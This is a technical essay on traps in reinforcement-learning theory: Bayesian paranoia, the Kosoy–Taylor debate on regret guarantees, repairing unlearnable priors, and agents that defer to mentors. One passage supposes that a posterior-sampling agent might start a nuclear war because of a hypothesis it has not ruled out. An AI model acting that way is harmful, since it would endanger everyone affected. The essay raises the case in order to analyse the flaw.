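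A universal prior can favour any computable policy, so it can make any computable policy look intelligent. Legg–Hutter intelligence is a policy's average value across environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a score within ε of the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score within ε of the minimum when the evaluator measures its intelligence with a different prior.

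They also show that ignoring the prior doesn't help. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a "buddy" environment that replays a history leading to their first relevant disagreement. It then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as the policy would, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

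None of this can happen in a learnable class, where Bayes-optimal policies have vanishing regret for every prior that gives each hypothesis positive weight. Mutual safety therefore gives a finite class of finite processes a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of prior, which AIXI lacks. Leike and Hutter mention a similar exception in their setting, for ergodic Markov decision processes with a horizon that grows without bound.

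### An agent that never lifts its arm

Kosoy calls a milder version of this failure "Bayesian paranoia". It can occur without anyone choosing a malicious prior. If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm would send it to hell, it will never lift the arm and so never find out that this is false. The hypothesis is simple, so a simplicity prior may give it considerable weight.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step with its arm down. If lifting the arm is harmless, the agent can reach some fruit and earn 0.51 per step. If lifting the arm is fatal with probability q, its expected value is 0.51(1−q) per step. The possible gain is so small that the agent keeps its arm down forever if q is above 0.0196, or about 2 percent.

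The opposite hypothesis, under which keeping the arm down is fatal, is just as simple, but it offsets the danger of lifting the arm only until the agent has kept its arm down and survived. Suppose each hypothesis has a probability of 2 percent. If the fruit is there from the start, the two dangers cancel and the agent lifts its arm. But if the fruit appears only at the second step and the agent has kept its arm down until then, its survival refutes the hypothesis that keeping the arm down is fatal and raises the probability that lifting it is fatal to about 0.0204. Nothing now offsets this danger, so the agent never reaches for the fruit.

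Experience alone can therefore make an agent's beliefs lopsided, even if its prior was symmetrical. The agent has survived everything it has done so far, but it still suspects that anything else could be a trap. It will tolerate more suspicion for a larger improvement, so paranoia is most likely to keep an agent from small improvements when it is already doing well.

### Curing or using the fear

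*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling (another name for posterior sampling), can alleviate the problem of dogmatic priors. It does make the agent leave a bad policy eventually, but in a class with traps it reduces regret in some environments only by increasing it in others. Suppose an agent gives (pit, 0.5, 0.3) a probability of 99 percent and (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) a probability of 1 percent. These probabilities don't change while it pulls lever 2. In each episode it has a 1 percent chance of drawing the second hypothesis and pulling lever 1, so it does this after a hundred episodes on average. With episodes of fixed length, its regret as γ approaches one tends to 0 under (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and to 0.5 under (pit, 0.5, 0.3). The Bayes-optimal agent never pulls lever 1, so its regret tends to 0.4 and 0 respectively.

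Random exploration has the same drawback. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents an agent, AIQI, that predicts its own future rewards instead of modelling the environment. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen distance ε of the best attainable future value, if the class of predictors it considers includes the correct one. AIXI and all other deterministic policies fail this criterion for every ε below 1/4. AIQI succeeds partly because it takes a random action with a fixed probability τ at every step. With τ = 0.01 on the lever machine (0.9, 0.5, pit), it pulls lever 3 and falls into the pit within about 300 steps on average. It meets the criterion in the pit, but its regret counted from the first step tends to 0.9.

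Ebtekar and Cohen instead use the possibility of hell to make their agent safe. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step can gain at most 0.1 from trying something new. If L = 999, a one in 10,000 chance that the new action leads to −L for ever is enough to deter it. If the worst possible reward were 0, the chance would have to be one in ten. The agent therefore keeps doing what has kept its rewards high, and avoids actions whose consequences it can't predict from experience.

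Such an agent would soon stop improving on its own, so it also learns from mentors. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, which become less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's total regret relative to its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and that its own optimising policy never triggers an event with a simple enough description before a mentor has triggered it. They state that an agent can't guarantee safety in fully general environments without outside guidance, which agrees with the unlearnability of the class. Their guarantee is weak if the mentors are poor, and it uses a fixed discount rate.

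Another option is not to assign probabilities to the dangerous hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments with two-armed machines. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of winning can also produce a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and this probability can be badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for the arms' chances of winning but none for whether the world is safe or risky. An agent that plans for the worst case doesn't depend on a correct estimate of the danger, but it can be as cautious as a paranoid one. Given (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and (pit, 0.5, 0.3), the policy with the best worst-case value is to pull lever 2 forever.

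### Is some optimism part of rationality?

Kosoy suspects that our intuitive notion of rationality includes a degree of optimism. She says that when scientists first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, they arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. They had few other ways to make progress, and their optimism turned out to be justified.

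According to Kosoy, people first worried seriously about a physics experiment when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was built, or earlier, if one counts Edward Teller's suggestion during the Manhattan Project that an atom bomb might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the atmosphere. In both cases, physicists already knew enough to name a specific danger. She adds that this is no reason to ignore risks to humanity's survival.

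Humanity's track record is evidence against extreme paranoia. If each new kind of experiment had an independent 1 percent chance of destroying the world, humanity would have had only about a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 kinds. But this evidence is subject to the same selection effect as the record of evolution, and it can't exclude smaller risks. If the risk were one in 10,000 per kind, the chance of surviving all 500 would be about 95 percent, but an agent that kept trying new kinds forever would eventually destroy the world.

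The early experimenters may also have needed less optimism than Kosoy supposes. Lightning had struck the Earth throughout its history, and fires had set off chemical reactions, without destroying the world. Someone who assumed that the laws of nature are the same in a laboratory as in a thunderstorm already had good evidence that small sparks were safe. That assumption is a specific claim about physics. Unlike general optimism, it gives no reason to think that experiments are safe if they create conditions with no natural counterpart.

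### Taylor and Kosoy on regret guarantees

In 2018, Kosoy and Taylor debated whether a theory of intelligence should require regret guarantees at all. The debate began when Kosoy suggested that humanity lives in a favourable environment. A single person or small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, so history roughly resembles learning in episodes, with each human life as one episode.

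Taylor objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The scientific and political knowledge that the CFC problem required isn't innate, and nobody could have discovered it all in one lifetime. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, whatever method it uses. Each generation builds on what earlier ones knew, as a learner does from episode to episode. Kosoy also doubted that CFCs were a good test, because governments acted only after some damage was apparent and no small group could easily have used CFCs to destroy humanity.

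She then proposed a more gradual picture, in which evolution explores first, then humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups. Each explorer is more powerful than the last and inherits its knowledge. The environment is favourable if each can use that knowledge to explore a new layer of reality with little risk.

Taylor did not think the present layer meets this description, because exploring it fully would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite, because people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. An agent that uses posterior sampling, for example, doesn't try actions that its beliefs rule out. She wanted to describe the environments in which an agent can consistently learn enough about a trap before reaching it.

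Taylor's next objection concerned an agent that gives a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Under posterior sampling, this agent would have a 5 percent chance of starting a war in each learning period. If the agent's beliefs don't change, the chance of a war exceeds one half after 14 periods.

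Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy, which favours peace, would lose value much faster under that hypothesis than under the alternative. This argument holds if the pro-war hypothesis predicts visible trouble in peacetime, such as frequent disasters from other technologies. Peace is then like a safe lever that wins with different probabilities under the two hypotheses. But if the hypotheses differ only on what follows a war, peace provides no evidence to distinguish them, and the agent would need another reason to discard the pro-war hypothesis, such as an optimistic prior.

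An agent that maximises expected utility avoids this problem. If peace is worth 0.5, and war is worth 0.9 under the 5 percent hypothesis and 0 otherwise, war has an expected value of 0.045, so the agent never starts one, even though it has the same beliefs as the posterior sampler. Posterior sampling is reasonable only when trying out a false hypothesis does no lasting damage, a property that mutual safety provides.

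Kosoy then gave Taylor the two-button example and asked what assumption could rule out one of the hypotheses. Taylor answered that one should keep both. In her view, guarantees of asymptotic optimality suit bounded problems but can't apply to steering a civilisation, where one should maximise expected utility with a fixed prior, as AIXI does. She expected learning theory to offer insights into which prior to use, but not to produce an algorithm she would trust with large real-world decisions.

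The first of Kosoy's two reasons against abandoning regret guarantees was computational. Posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in some learnable classes with a feasible amount of computation, but she suspected that no feasible method does so in general, though she had no proof at the time. The 3-SAT construction described earlier supports her suspicion by showing that even approximating the Bayes-optimal value is NP-hard when the class may contain traps. Taylor's proposal therefore defines a goal that a real agent can't always come near, although this doesn't show that it is the wrong goal.

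Her second reason was that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligence works. Intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct, and evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Both facts are easier to explain if intelligent agents do well in all or most environments than if they do well only on average over a vast range of imaginary ones. An agent that is optimal on average may still be paranoid in the actual world.

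Taylor replied that success in the actual world is no coincidence, because evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work. But she conceded that Bayesian theory leaves unexplained why there is a simple prior that does well in this universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. Kosoy agreed that evolution should produce a prior that is a compressed description of real physics. She added that the prior must also be approximately learnable, since an agent can give the truth a high probability and still perform badly.

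Taylor is right that regret guarantees can't settle choices like nuclear war. When the agent can't learn from the safe options which hypothesis is true, no agent can have vanishing regret under both, and someone still has to decide. Kosoy gives another argument that supports Taylor. If an agent thinks both hypotheses about the two buttons are equally likely, replacing its uncertainty with a fair coin inside the environment changes regret but not the expected utility of any policy.

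But the results of maximising expected utility depend on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that for almost any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which an agent maximising expected utility would follow that policy. Using a simplicity prior therefore does not rule out an agent that does nothing or one that starts wars. Ruling them out requires facts about the actual world, and Kosoy wants a learning theory to identify those facts.

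Evolution can provide only part of this information. If a poisonous berry kills 990 of 1,000 animals, the ten that distrusted it survive and pass on their distrust. A trap for an individual is a recoverable loss for the species, so selection can adjust the fear of berries, cliffs and snakes to roughly the right level. Selection can't do the same for a disaster that kills everyone, because no one survives to pass on the right degree of caution. Inherited priors may therefore answer Kosoy's question of why intelligence works in everyday life, but there is little reason to trust them on the civilisation-scale choices that concern Taylor.

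## Can a prior that violates the condition be repaired?

A designer with an unlearnable prior can remove some of its hypotheses, change their weights, redraw the boundaries between them, or keep the prior and give the agent someone to ask. Only the last option adds information about the environment. The others either lower regret under some hypotheses by raising it under others, or change what counts as regret.

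### Dropping hypotheses

The simplest repair is to delete hypotheses until the rest are mutually safe. Suppose a designer considers four lever machines possible:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Best lever | Safe levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, pit) | 35% | 1 | 1, 2 |
| (0.5, 0.9, pit) | 25% | 2 | 1, 2 |
| (pit, 0.9, 0.5) | 20% | 2 | 2, 3 |
| (pit, 0.5, 0.9) | 20% | 3 | 2, 3 |

Two hypotheses are mutually safe exactly when they are in neighbouring rows, so the largest mutually safe sets are three pairs, with total prior probabilities of 60, 45 and 40 percent. Suppose the designer keeps the most probable pair, which is the first two rows. Lever 1 is harmless under both, so the agent no longer considers that lever 1 might lead to the pit.

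Suppose that (pit, 0.5, 0.9) is true. An agent that starts with lever 1 falls into the pit at once. An agent that starts with lever 2 wins half the time, as (0.9, 0.5, pit) predicts. It becomes almost certain of that hypothesis, switches to lever 1 and falls into the pit too. If (pit, 0.9, 0.5) is true, the outcome depends on the first draw. A posterior sampler draws (0.9, 0.5, pit) with probability 0.35/0.60, or 58 percent, pulls lever 1 and falls into the pit. Otherwise it pulls lever 2, wins 90 percent of the time and keeps pulling that lever.

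A Bayes-optimal agent with the full prior avoids the second of these accidents. It starts with lever 2, which is safe under all four hypotheses, and keeps pulling it if it wins 90 percent of the time. If lever 2 wins half the time, the first hypothesis has a probability of 64 percent and the last has 36 percent, so pulling lever 1 is worth the risk. Under the designer's own prior, this agent's value tends to 0.72, compared with 0.615 for the posterior sampler that considers only the first two rows. The designer could recover the difference by using the deleted hypotheses to choose the order of the experiments.

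The loss from deleting hypotheses is limited. Suppose the deleted hypotheses held a share δ of the prior and the remaining ones form a finite, mutually safe class. Regret then tends to zero under each remaining hypothesis and is at most 1 under each deleted one, so the prior-weighted average regret is at most δ in the limit. This is acceptable if δ is 0.001, but not if it is 0.4, as it is here.

Checking whether a given class is mutually safe takes polynomial time, but finding the most probable mutually safe class is NP-hard in general. Suppose a machine has one lever per hypothesis, and any pairs of hypotheses can be designated incompatible. Under hypothesis i, lever i wins with probability 0.9, lever j leads to the pit if i and j are incompatible, and the other levers win with probability 0.5. A set of hypotheses is then mutually safe exactly when it contains no incompatible pair. If all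 hypotheses have equal weight, the most probable safe set is the largest one, which is the largest clique in a graph whose edges join compatible hypotheses. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard even to approximate the size of the largest clique in a graph with n vertices to within a factor of n^0.99.

In the two-button example, nothing favours one hypothesis over the other. Kosoy points out that at least one must be removed from the prior, and that a designer who wants to preserve the symmetry would have to remove both.

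She also wants an agent to keep avoiding further traps after it discovers that it was wrong to assume the truth lay in one part of its prior. This requires the designer to store the deleted hypotheses, because an agent that pulls lever 1 and lands in the pit has refuted both hypotheses it kept, and Bayes' rule then gives it no new beliefs.

### Making the prior more optimistic

Kosoy has also suggested keeping every hypothesis but lowering the weight of those in which the agent would do badly. Let ζ₀(k) be the original weight of hypothesis k, and let ζ(k) be its new weight. The new prior has to satisfy

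ζ(k) = ζ₀(k) · exp(−β · Regₖ(π_ζ)) / Z.

Here π_ζ is a slightly perturbed version of the Bayes-optimal policy for the new prior, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the optimism, and Z makes the weights add up to one. The new weights appear on both sides of the equation because they determine the policy, the policy determines the regrets, and the regrets determine the weights. A solution is a prior that these steps leave unchanged. Kosoy compares this to an equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player chooses the environment, the other chooses the policy, and both want low regret.

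The equation can be solved for the two buttons. Let x be the new weight of hypothesis X, under which A is the good button, and let p be the probability that the agent presses A. The original weights are equal. Kosoy leaves the form of the perturbation open but suggests something like a softmax, a rule that usually picks the better action and errs more often when the actions are close in value. With a parameter θ for the amount of error, the two conditions are

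ln(x/(1−x)) = β(2p − 1) and ln(p/(1−p)) = (2x − 1)/θ.

One solution is always x = p = 1/2, which leaves the prior unchanged. If β is greater than 4θ, there are two more, one favouring each button. For β = 5 and θ = 0.1, the solution that favours A has x = 0.993 and p = 0.99995. The agent is 99.3 percent sure that A is good, although it has seen no evidence. Its regret is almost 0 under X and almost 1 under Y, and the average over the original prior is still 1/2.

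The even solution is also unstable. If one starts with x = 0.51 and repeatedly computes the policy and the new weights, x rises to 0.62, then 0.985, then 0.993. Kosoy considers accepting only Pareto-efficient equilibria, meaning those where no other choice would be better for both players. This would exclude the even solution but leave the other two, so the designer would still have to pick a button. Even if the original weight on X is 60 percent, the same β and θ still allow a solution in which X has a weight of only 1 percent.

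The equation penalises regret rather than low reward, so it can also make an agent more cautious. Suppose the hypotheses are (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), with an initial weight of 80 percent, and its punishing copy (pit, 0.5, 0.3), with 20 percent. A Bayes-optimal agent with these weights pulls lever 1. Without the perturbation, the equation has more than one solution at β = 5. In one, the copy's weight falls to 2 percent and the agent pulls lever 1 with more confidence. In another, the agent always pulls lever 2. It then has no regret under the copy and a regret of 0.4 under the original, which raises the copy's weight to 65 percent and makes lever 2 the optimal choice.

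The perturbation can remove this second solution. Suppose the agent also occasionally pulls a random lever. If the copy is true, a patient agent eventually falls into the pit, so the copy is penalised whatever the agent intends. If the original is true, the first random pull of lever 1 shows that the lever is safe. Kosoy describes θ as optimism about slack (the ability to learn despite some errors or random exploration) and β as optimism about the ability to learn the environment at all. How to choose θ and β is an open question.

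But random pulls also penalise hypotheses that contain real dangers. Compare (0.9, 0.5, pit) with (0.9, 0.5, 0.3). Pulling lever 1 is the best policy under both, so the pair is harmless. Yet a patient agent that errs at random loses almost 0.9 under the first and very little under the second. With β = 5, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by a factor of about 90, because the agent's own errors would be fatal if the pit existed.

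Taylor called the equation a hack. She thought it makes the agent assume that its environment is magically favorable, when the agent should expect particular kinds of good fortune that follow from how the world works. She compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The calculations above support her, because the equation raises the weight of X without using any fact about buttons, and raises the weight of Y instead if the calculation starts slightly on the other side. She meant her list of physical regularities, such as the locality of effects, as a start on the missing theory.

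A designer who distrusts every choice of weights can have the agent plan for the worst case on the disputed question. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments on two-armed bandits with an agent that plans this way instead of assigning a probability to danger. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian's prior was correct, this agent behaved almost identically to a greedy Bayesian agent. When the worlds were relatively safe, it had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents.

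### Moving uncertainty inside a hypothesis

If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good, there is a single hypothesis and no regret. Kosoy generalises this observation. A prior over hypotheses can be averaged into one mixed environment, and a Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour depends only on that mixture. Its average regret is

Σₖ ζ(k) · V*ₖ(γ) − V*_mix(γ),

where V*ₖ is the best attainable value under hypothesis k and V*_mix is the best attainable value in the mixed environment. The second term stays the same however one divides the mixture into hypotheses. The first term depends on the division. For the two buttons as separate hypotheses, the formula gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the single environment with a coin, it gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

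Merging everything into one hypothesis always gives zero but leaves nothing to learn. The four lever machines allow a more useful division. By pulling lever 2, the agent can learn whether it is in one of the two middle rows, where that lever wins 90 percent of the time, or one of the outer rows, where it wins half the time. No safe experiment separates the two outer rows, so one can merge them into a single hypothesis M. Under M, a hidden draw has made the machine (0.9, 0.5, pit) with probability 7/11 and (pit, 0.5, 0.9) with probability 4/11. The best policy under M pulls lever 1 and has an expected value of about 0.57.

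With the original four hypotheses, the best attainable values average 0.9 and the mixture is worth 0.72, so the average regret is 0.18. With M and the two middle rows, the best attainable values also average 0.72, so the regret vanishes. At γ = 0.9999, the agent can pull lever 2 a hundred times, stay if it wins more than 70 times, and otherwise switch to lever 1. This strategy keeps its regret below 0.001 under all three hypotheses.

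Kosoy expects that a mixture can typically be divided in many ways for which its value equals the average value of its parts in the limit as γ approaches one. In her terms, each of these divisions represents some of the information that the agent can learn, even if it can't learn everything. The agent no longer sees the full state of M, because the result of the draw is hidden. The definition of learnability still applies to M, but the test for mutual safety in finite processes does not apply directly.

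However, the agent's behaviour hasn't changed; only the standard of comparison has fallen. If the machine is really (pit, 0.5, 0.9), the agent still pulls lever 1 and earns nothing from then on. What used to count as a regret of 0.9 now counts as bad luck within M.

Whether that matters depends on why one wants the guarantee. Kosoy wants regret bounds partly to measure how much experience an agent needs, and she proposes redividing the prior for this purpose. The hundred pulls of lever 2 are such a measure, and they remain meaningful even though part of the prior is unlearnable. To certify that an agent is safe, she instead suggests a subjective regret bound, and to explain why intelligent agents succeed in the actual world, she suggests a baseline policy that is already safe. Both require knowledge from outside the prior.

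### Asking someone who knows

Suppose the agent at the two buttons may let a person press for it, and the person knows which button is good. Each hypothesis now also describes the person, who presses A under X and B under Y. Delegating the first press leads to a reward of 1 forever in both cases. Delegation is optimal under both hypotheses, so adding this action makes the pair mutually safe without removing or reweighting either hypothesis.

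Delegation can help even if the helper performs too poorly for this. As in Kosoy's 2019 theorem, the choices of a helper who avoids traps can reveal the true hypothesis, even when no safe lever does.

A helper who knows no more than the agent can't teach it anything. If such a helper tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons, the worst-case regret is still 1/2. Kosoy states in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the designer's knowledge of the world limits how much utility anyone can guarantee.

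That note also covers helpers who have only beliefs about the environment. If the agent regards these beliefs as well calibrated, then in the limit it does as well as the best policy, judged by the helper's beliefs. For example, if the helper gives hypothesis X a probability of 80 percent, the agent secures an expected value of 0.8 according to the helper. With this subjective guarantee, people can expect running the agent to be about as good as anything they could have planned themselves, but they aren't protected from their own mistakes.

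Careless helpers are a more serious problem than ignorant ones. Suppose the earlier helper, who pulls lever 2 most of the time and the best lever 10 percent of the time, also slips once in a thousand pulls and lands in the pit. The agent needs about ten delegations to learn which lever is best, so the helper ruins about 1 percent of runs. The regret stays near 0.009 however patient the agent is.

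### How fast an agent can become independent

Recent work measures both how much the agent loses and how often it has to ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues consider a task of T steps in which each state is described by n numbers, and they measure regret against the mentor's performance from the first step. An agent that falls into a pit the mentor would have avoided therefore accumulates regret until the task ends.

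The main assumption is local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance d from the current one, the probabilities of the next states differ by at most L·d from those after the action the mentor would take in the current state, for a constant L. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the environment doesn't concentrate too heavily on particular states. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce.

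The agent works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action in the current state. It learns from the mentor's answers at a limited number of randomly chosen steps.
2. The agent looks for the nearest state, among those it has asked about because they were unfamiliar, in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.

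The prediction may still be wrong, but then the agent only takes an action that was right in a very similar state. If n = 1 and T is 100 million, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks at about a million random steps and the learning algorithm makes about 100 mistakes over the whole task. The distance threshold is 0.0001, so each mistake changes the course of events with probability at most 0.0001·L. Together, the mistakes put a share of about 0.01·L of the reward at risk, and the mentor must answer at about 1 percent of the steps.

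In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to logarithmic factors. Regret per step tends to zero, but the rate depends heavily on n. Halving regret per step takes 16 times as many steps for n = 1, which matches Kosoy's bound for finite processes, and about four million times as many for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could improve the bound considerably.

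An agent that can ask a mentor for help still needs assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that local generalization alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy is arbitrary, any algorithm that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor can avoid one with certainty. Restricting the mentor's policy therefore partly substitutes for the mutual safety condition used for an agent acting alone.

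Ebtekar and Cohen need no measure of similarity and allow the environment to depend on the whole past. Their agent matches or nearly matches the best of its mentors on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The exact exponent is 2/3 plus an arbitrarily small number, and the comparison excludes mentors whom the agent almost never consults. At step t, if no mentor is in control, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for (ln t)/(6(1−γ)) steps.

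These handovers decline very slowly. At γ = 0.99, they alone put a mentor in control about 70 percent of the time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion.

Their guarantee also differs from learnability as γ approaches one. It compares the agent with the mentors starting from the history the agent has reached, so it does not count losses from earlier mistakes. The bound contains a term proportional to 1/(1−γ)³, while the effective horizon grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ). A more patient agent therefore has to wait many more horizons before the bound constrains its performance. Preventing early damage depends on their separate safety result, under which the agent leaves simple unprecedented events to its mentors.

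### When help is scarce

All these methods need people who are available and an agent that knows when to consult them. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that consulting people may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that in high-stakes settings, people should not deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some to deploy them anyway.

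Recognising an unfamiliar situation is difficult too. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and still ran to the right. They then tested rules for when to hand control to an expert. Several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking the expert at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at each step.

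An agent without a mentor may still have the option to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that receives a new input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned beforehand. Committing yields a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unbounded. The agent's choices don't affect later inputs, so a catastrophe in this model is a huge loss in one round rather than a state the agent can't leave.

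The agent knows that committing is beneficial at one familiar input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. Committing at distance d therefore loses at most L·d, so experiments near the familiar input risk only small losses. The agent considers committing only within a trusted region, whose radius grows with the planned number of rounds, and abstains where the evidence shows that committing is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the dimension of the inputs.

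Abstaining also has limits. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might yield 1 each time, or it might lose about L·T, which is comparable to the most the agent could gain over all T rounds. Abstaining does not reveal which is true, so the agent faces the same problem as in the two-button example. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case.

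### Exploring in layers

An agent that expands a familiar region needs a place to start, and Kosoy proposes a baseline policy that is already safe. An individual's baseline comes from what other people have learned, and some of humanity's comes from instinct. For an AI system, she suggests imitating people and then improving on them through quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best few percent of what the baseline might do. If the agent chooses from the best 1 percent, no outcome becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline.

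She also gave a more exact form to her picture of successively more powerful explorers, from evolution to individuals. It requires that

1. the first learner falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step;
2. it runs for T₀ steps, where ε₀T₀ is much smaller than one;
3. a second learner, which starts with everything the first has observed, then falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁, and so on for each later learner.

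The first learner's observations protect the second learner by ruling out hypotheses that would have misled it. Kosoy's expanding safety envelope is an example with no risk.

If the layers carry some risk, their total risk must stay small. Suppose the first layer lasts 1,000 steps with a risk of one in a million per step, and each later layer lasts ten times as long as the one before. If the risk per step falls by a factor of 100 from layer to layer, the total over all layers is about 0.11 percent. If it falls only by a factor of ten, every layer adds 0.1 percent, and an agent that passes through 1,000 layers has a 63 percent chance of ending in a trap. For regret to vanish, even the 0.11 percent total would have to shrink to zero as γ approaches one.

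Taylor doubted that the history of life supports such an assumption. Most species have gone extinct, and she would not accept an outcome in which 99 percent of humans died just because the survivors could rebuild. She found the research approach interesting but objected to the idea that an algorithm that works only in such environments would be safe to run in this world.

Kosoy herself wasn't sure whether saying that the world contains fatal risks, but that people always learn enough to avoid them in time, amounts to more than assuming that the prior is learnable. This is a claim about the prior as a whole, because whether one layer prepares the agent for the next depends on which other hypotheses the agent must rule out.
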